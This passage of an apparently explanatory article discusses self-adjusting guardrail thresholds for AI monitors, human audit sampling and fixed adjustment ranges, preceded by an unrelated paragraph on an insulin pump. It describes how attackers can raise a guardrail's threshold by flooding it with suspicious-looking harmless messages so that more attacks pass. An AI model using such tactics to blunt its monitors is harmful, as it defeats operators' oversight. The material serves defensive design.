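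*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a later analysis of four studies with 90 to 324 participants each, found similar gains and at most minimal increases in low readings or adverse events. Every study lasted 13 weeks, which is long enough to show that the pump finds suitable doses but not that it keeps up with a child through years of growth.

Even this pump, which can adapt to changes in the user's body, relies on the insulin's strength staying the same. It learns its doses for standard-strength insulin, U100. If a user switches to U200, which is twice as concentrated, every learned dose delivers twice as much insulin. The pump can't adjust for this on its own, so the user has to erase everything it has learned before the switch and enter half their real body weight.

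### When the threshold follows the hazard

A program that adjusts its own guardrail threshold needs messages that staff know to be harmless. Checking every message is expensive, so an operator may treat all unreported messages as harmless. Some of them will be attacks, and if attacks become more common, the program will raise the threshold to keep the number of flags down.

Suppose that 2% of the messages treated as harmless are in fact harmful. Of 10,000 such messages, 200 are harmful, but the program holds the flags at 1%, or 100. Even if the guardrail ranked messages perfectly and every flag hit an attack, half of the attacks would get through. The table also gives the result for the bell-curve guardrail, which starts with a catch rate of 75%:

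| Harmful share of messages treated as harmless | Highest possible catch rate | Catch rate of the bell-curve guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 2% | 50% | 45% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If 2% of messages were harmful, a frozen threshold would still catch 75% of them, and the share of flagged messages would rise to about 2.5%, an obvious warning on a control chart. The self-adjusting threshold lowers the catch rate and also removes that warning. The only remaining sign is the threshold's rise from 2.3 to 3.1, so an operator who uses this method should chart the threshold as well as the flags.

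Attackers could cause this deliberately by sending many harmless messages that look suspicious. With a step size of 0.1, five false alarms in quick succession raise the threshold by about 0.5, which cuts the catch rate from 75% to 57%.

Monitors that learn what is normal have the same weakness. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of monitors meant to detect when a language model's answers get worse over a long conversation. The answers began to get worse from the first turn, so the monitors learned what was normal from answers that were already declining.

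One remedy is to have people check some of the cases the system lets through. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes this for systems that must recognise inputs unlike anything in their training data. People label every input the system flags and a small random share of the rest. If the share is 1%, each miss they find there counts as 100, which gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of misses. The system then moves its flagging threshold only as far as a cautious version of that estimate allows.

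For the service with 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages a day, a 1% sample means reading about 990 extra messages a day to find one missed attack every four days. This is slow, but the sample would reveal a large rise in attacks within a day or two. The method also depends on correct labels. *ASAT* (2025), which extends the idea, assumes experts provide the labels and leaves mistaken ones to later work.

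### The settings that stay fixed

Self-adjustment replaces one fixed number with several. Even the simplest rule needs somebody to choose the target, the step size and the range in which the threshold may move, and each can go out of date. A target false-alarm rate of 1% may suit two reviewers and 10,000 messages a day, but at 30,000 messages it produces three times as many false alarms. If the operator lets the agent issue refunds, missed attacks do more harm, but the target stays at 1%.

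The right step size depends on the scale of the scores, so an update that stretches the scale makes every step too small. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to multiply the step size by the gap between the highest and lowest recent scores. Someone must then choose how many scores count as recent. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several fast and slow controllers so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice, though someone still has to choose the controllers.

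The choice of model matters too, because a threshold that adapts to users' feedback relies on the model's probabilities. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for deciding when an assistant should offer help, and the one that ranked cases best gave the least accurate probabilities. A vendor who chose a model only for how well it ranks cases could make the adaptation worse.

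*DriftGuard* (2026) checks whether an agent's stored memories are starting to mislead it. Like Leong's monitor, it has a fixed alarm threshold, which its developers choose using a held-out set of recorded runs and freeze before deployment.

### Adjustment within limits

A setting that changes by itself is harder to certify, because an auditor can't test every value it takes. The usual compromise is to let the program adjust the setting only within a fixed range and to call in a person when the setting reaches either end.

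For the bell-curve guardrail, the range might be 2.05 to 2.58:

| | Lower end (2.05) | Upper end (2.58) |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| True-positive rate | 83% | 66% |

An auditor then needs to test only the two ends of the range. Raising a threshold can never increase false alarms or reduce misses, so every value in between gives at most 2% false alarms and catches at least 66% of attacks, as long as the scores don't change. The approved range in the FDA's change control plans works similarly. Written rules like LiSA's can't be ordered this way, so an auditor learns little about the rest by testing a few.

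The step size has to suit the range. With a step of 0.1, chance alone would push this threshold to one end again and again, and staff would soon start to ignore it. Chance would almost never push the threshold that far if the step were 0.01.

Suppose the share of harmful messages among those treated as harmless rises to 2%. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold reaches its limit of 2.58 after about 2,300 messages. The guardrail still catches 66% of attacks, compared with 45% without the limit, and flags 1.8% of messages. If there are no extra attacks but a software update adds 0.5 to every score, the threshold again rises to 2.58 and stops, and the guardrail flags 1.9% of messages.

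The program can't tell these situations apart, but the threshold should go up to about 2.83 after the update and back down during the attacks. A person can find out which situation it is by rescoring stored harmless prompts, as after any update. If the guardrail flags 1.9% of them at a threshold of 2.58, the scores have moved. If it still flags 0.5%, the traffic has changed, and somebody should read the flagged messages.

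*Nautilus Compass* (2026) detects when an agent drifts from its intended role, and users mark its alerts as right or wrong. Before proposing a new version based on their answers, the program runs the old and new versions through the same test to catch changes that make it worse. The test has only 100 artificial prompts, so it would miss small losses.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, score an agent's whole run, including the documents it retrieves and the tools it uses. If the risk crosses a limit partway through, the agent has to stop, try a safer tool or hand the case to a person. Their method also gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one, and calculates how many past runs the threshold effectively rests on:

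effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 1,000 runs are on file but only 20 resemble the current one and share the weight equally, the effective number of runs is 20. That is far too few to support a 1% failure target, since one failure in 20 is 5%. A low effective number is a good reason to involve a person, because it means the agent has moved into situations where the operator has little experience.

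Fixed limits also need upkeep. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the false alarm rates at the two ends of the range, 2.05 and 2.58, rise from 2.0% and 0.5% to about 6% and 1.9%, and the auditor's results no longer apply. The operator has to test both ends again and probably move them.
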